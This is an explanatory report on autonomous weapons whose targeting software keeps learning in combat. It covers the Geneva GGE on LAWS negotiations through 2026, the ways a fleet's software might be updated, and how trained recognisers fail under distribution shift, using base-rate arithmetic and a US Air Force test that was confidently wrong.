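# Autonomous weapons that learn in the field: drift, failure under changed conditions, and the risk of escalation

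## What it means for a weapon to learn in the field

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, can identify, select and attack targets without anyone approving each strike. Some autonomous weapons use simple sensors and fixed rules. Others use machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers can finish the learning before the weapon enters service and leave the software unchanged after that, or they can let the learning continue. A weapon that learns in the field keeps changing its behaviour using data it gathers in combat, and no person approves each change.

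### Which weapons count as autonomous

For more than a decade, governments have argued about how to define autonomous weapons, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has 128 parties and restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) kept a running draft of possible rules. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a system as one or more weapons joined to other technology so that together they can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening during those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand or if a force uses it only to destroy objects.

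That wording was provisional, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a June 2026 version followed by a final report. The parties agreed on the final text on 5 September 2026. Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that it is non-binding. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected that states had cut references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the text. Learning in the field would make all four harder to maintain.

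Shortly before the adoption, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the group's chair said that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone that can complete an attack alone would therefore count even if its crew usually approve each strike. The chair also distinguished between personnel choosing a particular formation to attack and personnel specifying a category of targets within which the weapon finds its own. An order to attack any armoured vehicle in an area specifies only a category, so a weapon given that order can still fall under the characterisation.

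A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon so long as it cannot select and attack targets without a person. The pilot may be a thousand kilometres away, but still chooses the target and gives the command. Software that only advises a commander, for instance by ranking possible targets on a screen, is not an autonomous weapon either, because a person still has to order the attack.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting advisory software under the same oversight as weapons wherever machine learning contributes to a decision to use lethal force. Its concern about influence is reasonable, because a commander who trusts a bad target list may strike the wrong house. But when advisory software changes overnight, a person still decides whether to strike, whereas an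 autonomous weapon acts on its changes without that check.

### How software learns to recognise a target

To build a program that recognises armoured vehicles from the air, for example, developers collect aerial photographs, and people label each one by what it shows, such as a tank, a lorry or an empty field. The program converts the pixels of a photograph into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely it is that an armoured vehicle is in view. It calculates the score using adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. The parameters are arbitrary at the start, so the scores are too.

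The developers also choose an objective, a formula that expresses the gap between scores and labels as one number, which training is meant to minimize. Suppose a photograph of a tank scores 0.3 and its label is 1. The training procedure calculates which direction to change each parameter to raise the score, changes each one slightly, and moves on to the next photographs. After enough rounds, the scores mostly match the labels.

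Developers test a finished model on held-out data, which are labelled photographs kept out of training, because a model can match its training photographs by memorising them. If it gets 950 out of 1,000 right, its accuracy on photographs of that sort is about 95%. This figure applies to similar places, seasons and cameras, and to the parameters the model had when it was tested. In war, any weapon may encounter places and seasons unlike those in the test, and a weapon that learns in the field may also no longer have the parameters that were tested.

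In reinforcement learning, a program learns without labelled answers by trying actions, receiving a score for the results and adjusting its parameters to score better. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players of the board game Go after learning by playing against itself. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, describes reinforcement learning as a merger of training and use, and expects it to suit future weapons because a machine that learns during use copes better with uncertain surroundings. Describing the technique as a merger is a bit too broad. AlphaGo Zero learned in practice games, and a developer can freeze such a program's parameters before it is used. A weapon trained by reinforcement learning therefore does not necessarily learn in the field.

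A better test, at least in principle, is to show the weapon the same picture before and after a month of operations. A fixed model will give the picture the same score both times, but the score may change if the model has learned in between. A drone with a fixed model can still track a moving tank or fly around a hill because its inputs change from moment to moment, even though it always responds to a given input the same way.

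### Four arrangements for changing the software

Suppose an army buys a loitering drone, an aircraft that circles over an area looking for targets. It carries a few small guided munitions, recognises armoured vehicles through its camera and flies home afterwards. Before each flight, the crew set mission parameters that restrict it to armoured vehicles inside a square ten kilometres across, for at most forty minutes and two attacks. In the second month of the war, the enemy starts welding metal cages over its tanks, and the drone begins to fail to recognise them.

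A drone with a fixed model will keep missing the targets it fails to recognise, because it keeps the learned parameters that were approved when it entered service. The crew can fly it elsewhere, narrow its mission or ground it, but nothing that happens over the battlefield changes what the software recognises. The model therefore can't improve from experience in the field, but it can't pick up errors from it either.

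In periodic retraining, which is already under way in Ukraine, the drones' recordings go back to a team on the ground. People label the caged tanks in the recordings, and engineers train a new version of the model. Testers then check it on held-out pictures, including old ones, to see whether learning to recognize caged tanks has made it worse at recognizing other things. An authorized person approves the release, and technicians load it onto the drones. The process takes days at the quickest, or months where testing is slow or the team has few recordings, and the drones fly with the old model until it is finished.

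When a single drone learns on board, its own computer adjusts the parameters without the team's involvement, either during the flight or just after it. A change can therefore take effect within seconds or by the next sortie. People approve the learning procedure in advance, perhaps with limits on how far the parameters may move, but nobody approves the individual changes.

Nobody labels pictures during a flight, so the software needs another source of right answers. One option is self-labelling, in which it trains on its own guesses as if they were confirmed facts. For example, a drone might see a caged tank from the front, where the gun is plain, and give it a score of 0.95 for being an armoured vehicle. As the drone follows the vehicle and ends up looking down on the cage, the score drops to 0.4. The software then trains itself to recognise the overhead view as an armoured vehicle too.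 The army would want this if the vehicle really was a tank, but if it was a tractor with a long boom, the drone has learned to treat tractors seen from above as targets. Because each drone learns only from what it has seen, two that were identical when they left the factory may score the same picture differently a week later.

Many loitering munitions crash into their target, so one that learned on board would have only a single flight to learn from, and what it learned would be destroyed with it. The remaining arrangement, learning shared across a fleet, therefore suits cheap expendable drones better. Each drone sends its data or its parameter changes to a common server, or directly to other drones, and software merges them into a model that every drone then uses. Again, nobody approves the individual changes. They take effect within minutes where radio links are good, and much more slowly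 where the enemy is jamming them. Pooling can dilute one drone's odd experience among hundreds of ordinary ones, but it can also copy a mistake to every drone in the fleet before anyone has seen the first wrong strike.

Fleet learning that runs through a server on the ground is still learning in the field, rather than periodic retraining, if no person tests and approves each new version. An army could, for example, collect data centrally, retrain every night and send out the result automatically. Some arrangements fall in between, such as giving an officer two minutes to approve an update that nobody has tested. Although a person formally approves the change, the weapon is in practice much closer to one that learns without supervision.

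### What the learning may change

So far, learning has changed only how the drone recognizes targets. An army could limit learning to something narrower or extend it to other functions, and the risk depends a good deal on which it chooses.

A drone could be allowed to learn how to aim. If its munitions keep landing behind moving vehicles, the software learns to release them slightly ahead. The target stays the same and a mistake causes a miss, which is dangerous mainly when civilians are nearby. The drone could also be allowed to learn its route, for example to avoid valleys where it has lost its signal. This would usually be harmless, but it could be dangerous if learning moved the route over a town or a border.

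Learning that alters recognition changes which objects the drone classifies as armoured vehicles, and an error can cause it to misclassify a bus or an ambulance as one. Learning can also change which of the recognised vehicles the drone attacks, and when. Software rewarded for confirmed hits might learn to select stationary vehicles more often because they are easier to hit, but these are also more likely to have people nearby who are giving first aid or surrendering.

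Hua draws a similar boundary in military terms. Machines have long observed the battlefield and delivered force once a human had picked the target. New legal questions arise when the machine also takes over the weighing and deciding between those two steps. On that view, a weapon that learns to recognise or choose targets is more worrying than one that learns to aim. Lawyers draw a related distinction between learning that improves an approved behaviour and learning that produces a new one.

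The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS focuses on the mission instead of the software. It would have states limit target types, duration, area and the number of attacks, and ensure that the system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". In September, according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said it understood that the near-final text did not rule out autonomous functions, such as navigation, within mission parameters that a human had already authorised.

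A rule of this kind would stop the imaginary drone from extending its own flight to two hours. It is less clear whether it would stop the drone from counting the tractor as an armoured vehicle. No one has changed the order, "armoured vehicles only", but the set of objects that the software counts as armoured vehicles has changed. The rule could be read either way on whether that modifies a mission parameter.

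### Distribution shift, drift and feedback loops

Three terms from machine learning describe how such a weapon can go wrong. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train a system and the data it receives in use. The cages are one example. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give another, in which a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Distribution shift can affect any trained weapon, even one that doesn't learn in the field.

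Drift here means that a learning system's behaviour gradually moves away from what people tested and intended. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use the word more loosely, for performance that degrades after deployment, which can also happen to a fixed model when the world around it changes. In a learning weapon, the software itself changes, and each change may look small.

In a feedback loop, a system's actions shape the data it learns from next. If the drone finds tanks along one road, a learned route may send it back there, where it will collect more pictures of that road and fewer of anywhere else. Self-labelling strengthens the loop because the software's guesses then determine how the pictures are labelled as well as which ones are collected.

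### What is publicly known to exist

Armed forces already use weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human help, although outsiders often cannot tell how much help a given attack involved. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used public data from 2019 to 2024 to list 26 AI-enabled military systems, and marked 14 of them as deployed. One is the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition that has been widely used in Ukraine and reportedly has autonomous targeting. But the 14 also include Project Maven, an American command and targeting system, so being listed does not mean that a system attacks without human approval.

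In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) described lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development". Much of the difference between that judgement and the list probably arises because the Service counts only weapons that find and destroy a target without manual control. In November 2026, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported activists' claims that drones able to strike independently had been used in select instances but not widely rolled out. Anews noted the same month, in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), that public information does not always establish the human role in individual attacks.

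There is much less evidence for weapons that learn in the field. In 2016 a contributor to OxPol, a politics blog at Oxford University, wrote that there was no evidence of learning weapons in combat, and in 2020 Hua still treated them as a future possibility. Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not identify any weapon in their list as changing its own target recognition in combat without approval. As of November 2026, these sources contain no confirmed case.

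This is weak evidence that none exists. The list stops in 2024 and does not record whether a system's software keeps changing in service. Armies also have strong reasons to keep such a capability secret, and capturing a drone would not necessarily expose it, because the wreck holds only one set of parameters. To show that the parameters had changed in combat, an analyst would need an earlier copy of the same model, or a second drone with the same software version but different parameters. The analyst would then have to rule out an ordinary update from the manufacturer.

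## Three views on whether weapons should learn in the field

Governments and campaigners disagree about whether weapons should learn in the field, though nobody has confirmed a case of one doing so. One view is that weapons have to adapt because enemies do. Another is that states should ban weapons whose effects people cannot foresee, which would probably rule out many learning weapons. Diplomats in Geneva have drafted a compromise that would let a weapon learn as long as it stays within limits that people have set.

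These views overlap. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS contains a ban on unforeseeable effects and a clause on real-time learning, and an army could retrain its drones every week while complying with both. The views differ most on software that changes without anyone checking the change.

### Adapting as fast as the enemy

The military argument for adaptation is that enemies keep changing what they do. Crews hide tanks under cages, nets and branches, jam the radio links that drones depend on, and abandon a tactic once it stops working. An army that updates its weapons once a year will spend much of that year using software that was not built for the enemy's current methods. The humanitarian argument is that software that no longer recognises the enemy's vehicles may also be worse at telling them apart from civilian ones, so refusing to update it does not necessarily protect civilians.

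Ukraine is the best-known example of an army feeding combat data back into its software. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had stored about two million hours of battlefield footage since 2022. Its developers built it to show commanders several drone feeds on one screen, and later realized the recordings could be used to train software. In March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, announced that allies could train their own models on labelled images from Ukrainian combat flights.

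This is periodic retraining, or the collection of data for it. Ukraine's experience is good evidence that an army can gather training data on a huge scale during a war, but not that a drone can safely learn on its own. The number of hours in an archive also does not measure how well the resulting models recognise targets.

The potential benefit of learning in the field depends on how long retraining takes compared with how often the enemy changes. Suppose, for illustration, that the enemy alters the look of its tanks every sixty days, and that an army needs ten days to collect pictures, label them, train a model, test it and load it. Its drones would then fly with an outdated model for ten days in every sixty, or about 17% of the time. If the army released only one model a year, that model would be up to date for at most sixty days and outdated for at least 305, or about 84% of the year.

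On these numbers, faster retraining removes most of the problem while people still approve every version. Learning on board could remove at most the remaining 17%, and in practice less, because the drone must first encounter some of the altered tanks and then get correct labels for them from some source. But if the enemy adapts every five days, retraining that takes ten days would never catch up, and the army would have to choose between a model that is always out of date and one that changes without approval.

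A jamming crew can switch frequency in minutes, so a drone that learns which frequencies still work, or which valleys to avoid, gains information that no ground team could supply in time. This kind of learning doesn't change what the drone recognizes as a target. Camouflage does affect target recognition, but it takes longer to spread through an army because somebody has to make the cages and weld them onto vehicles. If this pattern holds generally, instant learning is most needed for tasks that pose fairly little danger to civilians, and least needed for recognizing targets, where a mistake can kill the wrong people.

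Advocates of learning in the field have a stronger argument when a weapon cannot be updated during its mission. An underwater vehicle on a patrol of several weeks, or a long-range drone behind heavy jamming, cannot receive a new model, however quickly the team at home produces one. Its commander can only call off the mission, narrow it in advance, or accept whatever the software does in unfamiliar situations. However, this argument applies to far fewer weapons than the general slogan about adapting to the enemy.

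In Geneva, governments that want few restrictions have mostly defended autonomy and said less about learning. According to a United Nations transcript of a meeting in September 2026, Russia said that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could significantly reduce the kind of harm that international humanitarian law exists to limit. It did not explain how or mention learning. Singapore's delegate was more specific in an earlier debate, also recorded in a United Nations transcript, and described an air defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to step in meaningfully.

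Singapore's example is a good reason to let some weapons fire without human approval, but it does little to justify letting them learn, because a fixed model can react just as quickly. To justify learning in the field, an army would have to show that it cannot wait for the next approved version and that the unapproved changes are right often enough to outperform the old model. The footage from Ukraine is relevant to the first point but hardly at all to the second.

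### Banning weapons whose effects nobody can foresee

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict, bases its view on the legal duties of the people who order an attack. They must distinguish soldiers from civilians, call off an attack that would do disproportionate harm, and take precautions. They cannot do these things without a reasonable idea of what the weapon will hit.

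The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) therefore urged states to keep a paragraph that prohibits the use of autonomous weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects, and a companion paragraph that requires autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC's delegate told the Geneva group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. By that test, learning alone does not make a weapon unlawful. If a navy confined a learning weapon to open sea where only enemy warships were sailing, its officers might be able to foresee its effects well enough even if they could not say exactly what the software had learned.

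The drone that hunts armoured vehicles would have more trouble. Its crew can at first rely on test results that show how often the model mistakes a tractor for a tank. But if the drone learns in the field for a week, its model is no longer the one that was tested. The crew may then know every limit on the mission and still not know which vehicles inside the ten-kilometre square the drone will attack.

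Singapore raised an objection that applies here. Its delegate said that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction, and that lawyers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. Canada suggested referring to effects that people can "reasonably" anticipate. The ICRC would probably accept much of this, since in its own paper it calls only for a weapon's functions to be "adequately" predictable and reliable. But a reasonable expectation needs some evidence, and evidence about a learning weapon starts to go out of date as soon as testing ends. People could measure whether that takes an afternoon or a year.

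The ICRC also wants two rules that the draft lacked. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, whether the weapons are triggered by a person's presence or use a target profile that represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not put civilians, or wounded and surrendering soldiers, at serious risk, as it had already explained in a position paper of December 2025. The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

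The ICRC illustrates the second rule with a civilian bus that is a lawful target only while it briefly carries soldiers, before it goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon with a fixed list of tanks and radars would never attack the bus. A weapon that learned from the morning's fighting that such buses carry soldiers might still attack one in the afternoon. The ICRC does not discuss learning in this passage, but its proposed rule would reduce the risk of such errors, because tanks do not switch between military and civilian use during the day as a bus can.

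Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, puts more weight on responsibility. In a statement to the Geneva group in March, it said that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control over the weapon. If a drone that learns in the field destroys a bus after a week of changes that nobody approved, the developer can point out that the original model passed its tests, and the commander that the order was for "armoured vehicles only". States agree in principle that responsibility stays with people, but investigators would still have to find out who could have foreseen the strike.

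The coalition's demands would also stand if the technology proved reliable. Anews summarised them as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, with restrictions on the rest. In September 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025) asked states to "reject the automation of killing". Someone who holds that position would object to a machine choosing to kill a person even if trials showed that it made fewer mistakes than soldiers. By contrast, better evidence about how a weapon behaves could change whether the ban on unforeseeable effects covers it.

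China has gone further than either organisation in naming learning itself. A working paper it submitted to the Geneva group in 2022 lists five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it works without human control throughout the task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it evolves. By evolution China means that the device learns on its own by interacting with its surroundings, and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what people expected.

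This may cover almost nothing, although it looks like a direct ban on learning in the field. The more natural reading is that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. An army could then avoid the rule by fitting an off switch, and it is hard to see why any army would want a weapon it could not stop. If each characteristic were enough by itself, the rule would be very broad, but it would still cover only learning that goes beyond human expectations. It might not cover a drone that gradually got better at recognising caged tanks, because its developers might have expected that improvement.

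### Learning inside limits that people set

Under the compromise, people set the mission parameters in advance and the software may improve itself within them. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS rules out learning only if it "significantly" modifies those parameters without human intervention. Under the draft, states should also ensure that people can switch the weapon off in good time, and should review any modification that significantly affects how it identifies, selects or attacks targets.

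In September, several governments argued for a broad idea of control that would suit such an arrangement. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel said that people can exercise judgement without continuously supervising a weapon, by designing the system, setting its operating parameters, planning the mission and deciding to activate it. Canada said that people could act before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances. Britain wanted to count controls across a weapon's whole life and warned against looking at only one moment.

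Governments disagree even about whether human control is necessary. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, an account of the talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, the United States argued in 2025 that international humanitarian law does not itself require human control. Britain agreed but said that people need control to comply with the law. None of these governments was speaking specifically about learning, but their arguments allow for it, because a commander who controls a weapon through limits set beforehand does not need to approve each change within those limits.

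The arrangement would give people firm control over where and how much the weapon can destroy, but weaker control over what it destroys. A developer can put the area boundary, the forty-minute clock and the limit of two attacks into a separate program that the learning software cannot alter. No such program can enforce "armoured vehicles only", because the learning model itself identifies armoured vehicles. A developer could add a second, fixed model to check the first one's choices, but it would reject the caged tanks that the drone had learned to recognise, which would remove the benefit of learning.

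Observers, including campaign groups and states outside the Convention, raised concerns about the wording early on, at an online meeting with the group's chair on 28 January. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some worried about the language on machine learning and the word "significantly". A few pointed out that developers update AI systems continuously, and wanted the text to require new training and technical support after each modification. A few also complained that the draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training, which they thought should be obligations.

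The word "significantly" is a weakness in the clause, because small changes add up. If a drone mistakes one tractor in a hundred for an armoured vehicle, and each night's learning raises that rate by a tenth, the rate after the first night is 1.1 in a hundred, which nobody would call a significant change. After thirty nights it is about seventeen in a hundred. Whether the drone has broken the rule depends on which version an inspector compares it with, yesterday's or the one that people tested, and the December clause does not specify this.

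The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, tried to tighten the language in the final week. When he introduced a revised draft on 3 September 2026, he said he now used the term "material" throughout because words like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to a United Nations transcript. He was describing subparagraph 37(d), which appears to have contained the rule on mission parameters at that point. "Material" may be a slight improvement, because lawyers often call a fact material if it would affect somebody's decision. A change could then count as material if a commander who knew of it would not have launched the drone. But the term includes no number or baseline, and the tractor example would cause much the same argument.

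Delegations kept negotiating through the following day, so the wording states adopted may differ from Thursday's draft. By Friday evening the numbering had changed again. Turkey then put on record its reading of paragraph 36(d). According to the United Nations transcript, it said the paragraph did not preclude autonomous functions for navigation or for self-protection within parameters that a human had already authorised. This shows that the text still contained a rule connected with mission parameters.

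Self-protection is a bigger exception than navigation. A drone can protect itself by turning away from a missile, which harms nobody, but if it fires at whatever seems to be tracking it, it is choosing targets. Learning could then change what the drone treats as a threat, even while the authorised area and duration stayed the same.

Turkey also said that references to control should not require constant direct human control, and that nothing in the report should oblige states to share source code or training data. The second condition would make it difficult for outsiders to check a learning weapon. No other delegation spoke on the matter before the chair suspended the meeting. Their silence does not make Turkey's reading an agreed interpretation, but the reading indicates how a state might defend a learning weapon under the clause.

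### What states agreed in 2026

The group's mandate ran out in 2026, and many governments wanted treaty negotiations to follow. The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/57 had called on the parties to work towards completing the group's text "with a view to future negotiations". In August Stop Killer Robots counted more than seventy states ready to negotiate on that text, 66 of them parties to the Convention. That is just over half of the 128 parties, but the Convention works by consensus, so even one state can hold up the rest.

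On 4 September, the last scheduled day, diplomats were unsure that there would be any agreement. Reporting for Reuters, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, attributed the doubts to US and Russian opposition. The chair stopped the clock that evening so the session could continue, and the group adopted its report by consensus. He later dated the adoption to Friday the 4th. The Dutch foreign minister announced it on Saturday the 5th, and The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the text was not yet public.

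To reach consensus, the chair removed references to predictability and reliability, a change that Human Rights Watch criticised. The ICRC had called these references, among others, essential in August. The chair also removed a paragraph that, in its December version, told states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that could not comply with the law. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty to some delegations, while "should" might weaken existing obligations.

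This was a considerable loss for the regulation of learning weapons, because rules on use alone would let an army build and stockpile them without considering whether their effects are foreseeable until someone wanted to launch one. According to the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. It still considered the report a solid basis for negotiations, and argued that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would settle nothing.

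Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. In a short statement, China welcomed the report and said it supported the continued development of rules, but did not mention evolution.

The parties met again from 16 to 20 November for the seventh of the Convention's five-yearly Review Conferences. Beforehand, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, and the ICRC had asked for negotiations in 2027. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a softer agreement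 to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028.

A group of experts has two years under the new mandate to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. A binding protocol is one possibility, Anews reported, but states have not committed to one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations the month before.

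Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among other military powers, for blocking stronger language. Russia's own statement in September is good evidence for the claim against it. The American position in November is less well documented, but Le Poidevin's September report and the American argument in 2025 that the law does not require human control both suggest that the activists were right about the United States too.

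States remain bound by existing humanitarian law. They also have a non-binding text, but it addresses learning only through mission parameters. Nothing agreed in 2026 forbids weapons from learning in the field. The parties have set themselves a 2028 deadline for a stronger agreement, and armies can retrain a drone many times before then.

### The questions of fact behind the dispute

Part of this disagreement is moral, and experiments will not resolve it. People who think a machine should never choose to kill a person will think so whatever the error rates are. But most of the argument among the governments and the ICRC is about how these weapons would behave, and evidence could narrow it.

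Whether weapons should learn in the field depends a good deal on how a fixed model fails when conditions change. If it only misses new targets, an army that keeps the software fixed gives up some military advantage but does civilians little harm, so the case for learning is purely military. If the weapon starts firing at the wrong objects because the model misidentifies them with high confidence, a fixed weapon can fail the ICRC's test of foreseeable effects too, and some kind of updating becomes necessary for safety. In either case, an army that can retrain, test and release a new version in two days has much less reason to let its drones learn on their own.

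The compromise works only if the software stays close to the version that people tested as it learns. It would do so if it corrected its own mistakes, and limits on area, time and number of attacks might then be enough to contain the remaining risk. But software that trains on its mistakes as if they were correct could change a great deal without crossing any of those limits. An enemy may also be able to cause such changes by showing the drone misleading examples. Even if learning usually improves a weapon, commanders and lawyers would need a way to detect any exceptions before the next attack, without retesting the weapon every night.

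A weapon that learns well, stays within its limits and obeys the law in every attack might, for those reasons, make its owner quicker to start a war or less able to stop one from spreading. The Geneva clause does not address this possibility.

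## How a trained weapon fails when conditions change

One argument for letting weapons learn is that a fixed model goes out of date. Critics of autonomous weapons make the same point for a different purpose. Colijn and Podar (2025) write in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that a model's accuracy degrades when the world changes and nobody retrains it. The damage depends on the kind of change, and on whether the model starts to miss real targets or to flag things that aren't targets.

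### Three ways the field can differ from the training data

Each training example pairs a picture, x, with a label, y. Together the examples have a joint distribution, P(x, y), which gives the probability of each picture turning up with each label. It splits into parts in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(y) is the mix of labels, such as the share of vehicles that are military. P(x | y) describes what vehicles with a given label look like. P(x) describes which pictures reach the camera, and P(y | x) is the chance that a given label is correct for a given picture. Training gives the model an estimate of P(y | x) that is reliable only for pictures like those in the training set.

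Snow, smoke or a new sensor changes the distribution of inputs, P(x), but not the probability of each label given an input, P(y | x), because a tank under snow is still a tank. Researchers call this covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night.

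When civilian traffic increases, P(y) changes because there are many more lorries for each tank, but P(x | y) stays the same because tanks and lorries look as they did before. Refugees filling a road could cause this shift in an afternoon, even in perfect weather and with only the types of vehicle found in the training set.

The meaning of an image changes if fighters start to carry weapons in civilian pickups. From above, a pickup with a tarpaulin over its bed looks the same as it did last month, when nearly all of them belonged to farmers, but now many belong to the enemy. Researchers call this concept shift, a change in P(y | x), the probability of a label given an image. Colijn and Podar mention changes in uniforms and in legal definitions as other causes. A sharper camera would not help, because the image no longer contains enough information to tell which pickups are armed, and somebody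 has to find that out from another source.

A strike in the US-Iran war shows how deadly outdated information about a target can be, although the fault seems to have been in a record rather than a trained model. On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people. Air Force Times reported that the building had been inside a naval compound until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Sources familiar with preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from intelligence that did not show the school. Former officials blamed people rather than AI, and Congress was still waiting for an official explanation.

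The three kinds of change often happen together. An army that moves its drones to a winter front faces snow, different traffic and new enemy habits, and an engineer who sees only that accuracy has fallen cannot tell which of them is responsible.

### When civilian traffic grows

Suppose a recogniser catches 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. If m is the share of vehicles that are military, the share of its flags that are right is

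0.95m ÷ (0.95m + 0.05(1 − m))

For every 10,000 vehicles that pass under the drone, this gives:

| Military share of traffic | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Flags that are right | All vehicles sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% | 95% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% | 95% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% | 95% |

The recogniser is 95% accurate in every row, so an officer who checked only its overall accuracy would not notice a problem even on the road where five flags in six are wrong. Software that used its own flags as training labels on that road would learn from about five civilian vehicles wrongly labelled as military for every military one.

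Of the three problems, this is the easiest to correct without retraining, if somebody knows the new proportions of military and civilian vehicles. A flag from this recogniser multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 19, since 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. If one vehicle in 100 is military, the odds after a flag are 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%. The crew could require a higher score before each attack, though the drone would then miss more tanks, or they could keep the drone away from the road.

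Having the drone estimate the proportions is less reliable. When 1% of vehicles are military, it flags about 6% of all vehicles, and working back from 6% to 1% is accurate only if the error rates are still exactly what the testers measured. If the rate of false flags has risen from 5% to 6%, the same calculation gives about 2%, twice the true share.

The arithmetic also helps explain why some American planners would tolerate weaker recognition at sea. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who published a book on Project Maven in 2026, described their argument in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast with an automatic transcript. They argue that once commercial ships have had time to leave a marked area of water, whatever remains is essentially hostile, so software that merely detects a vessel may be good enough. If 99% of the vessels were hostile, more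 than 99.9% of those flagged by the imaginary recogniser would be hostile. If a fishing fleet came back and made up half the traffic, one in twenty flagged vessels would be a fishing boat.

### Why the score stays high when accuracy falls

A drone's score looks like a probability, and in familiar conditions it can be used as one. Developers call a model calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the objects that score 0.9 are armoured vehicles. They can check this on held-out pictures and adjust the scores until they fit, but the adjustment is only right for similar pictures.

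The software combines the evidence in a picture into a single number, z, and converts it into a score with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). A z of 0 gives 0.5, a z of 3 gives 0.95 and a z of 6 gives 0.998. Training pushes z far from zero on the training photographs. Suppose that in desert photographs a long, dark, straight edge usually means a tank, so such an edge adds a lot to z. Over a snowy village, the edge of a barn roof may be longer, darker and straighter than anything in the training set, and the barn scores 0.998 as a tank. No term in the formula measures how unusual the picture is, and the software must give the barn one of only two labels.

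When the mix of vehicles changes, the scores stay the same because each vehicle looks as it did before. A lorry that mistakenly scored 0.95 last month will still score 0.95 today, but there are now many more lorries. A rule that lets drones attack only above a score of 0.9 may therefore prevent fewer mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, when an army needs it most.

### The Air Force experiment

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described such a failure in a test of an experimental target recognition program, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first worked with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It was then given data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and was right perhaps 25%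 of the time. Simpson was more worried by its confidence: "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

If 90% was the program's average score, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 65 points. But Simpson may have meant that the program gave a high score in nine cases out of ten. He did not explain what counted as right or how many pictures the test included. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account does not show which change caused the errors. His account is good evidence that a military recogniser can be confident and badly wrong, but weak evidence of how often that happens.

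No fuller account of the test seems to have been published since, and retellings have made it sound more like a combat result than it was. In 2026 Air Force Times wrote that the system had scored about 25% "in real conditions", although Simpson was describing an experiment.

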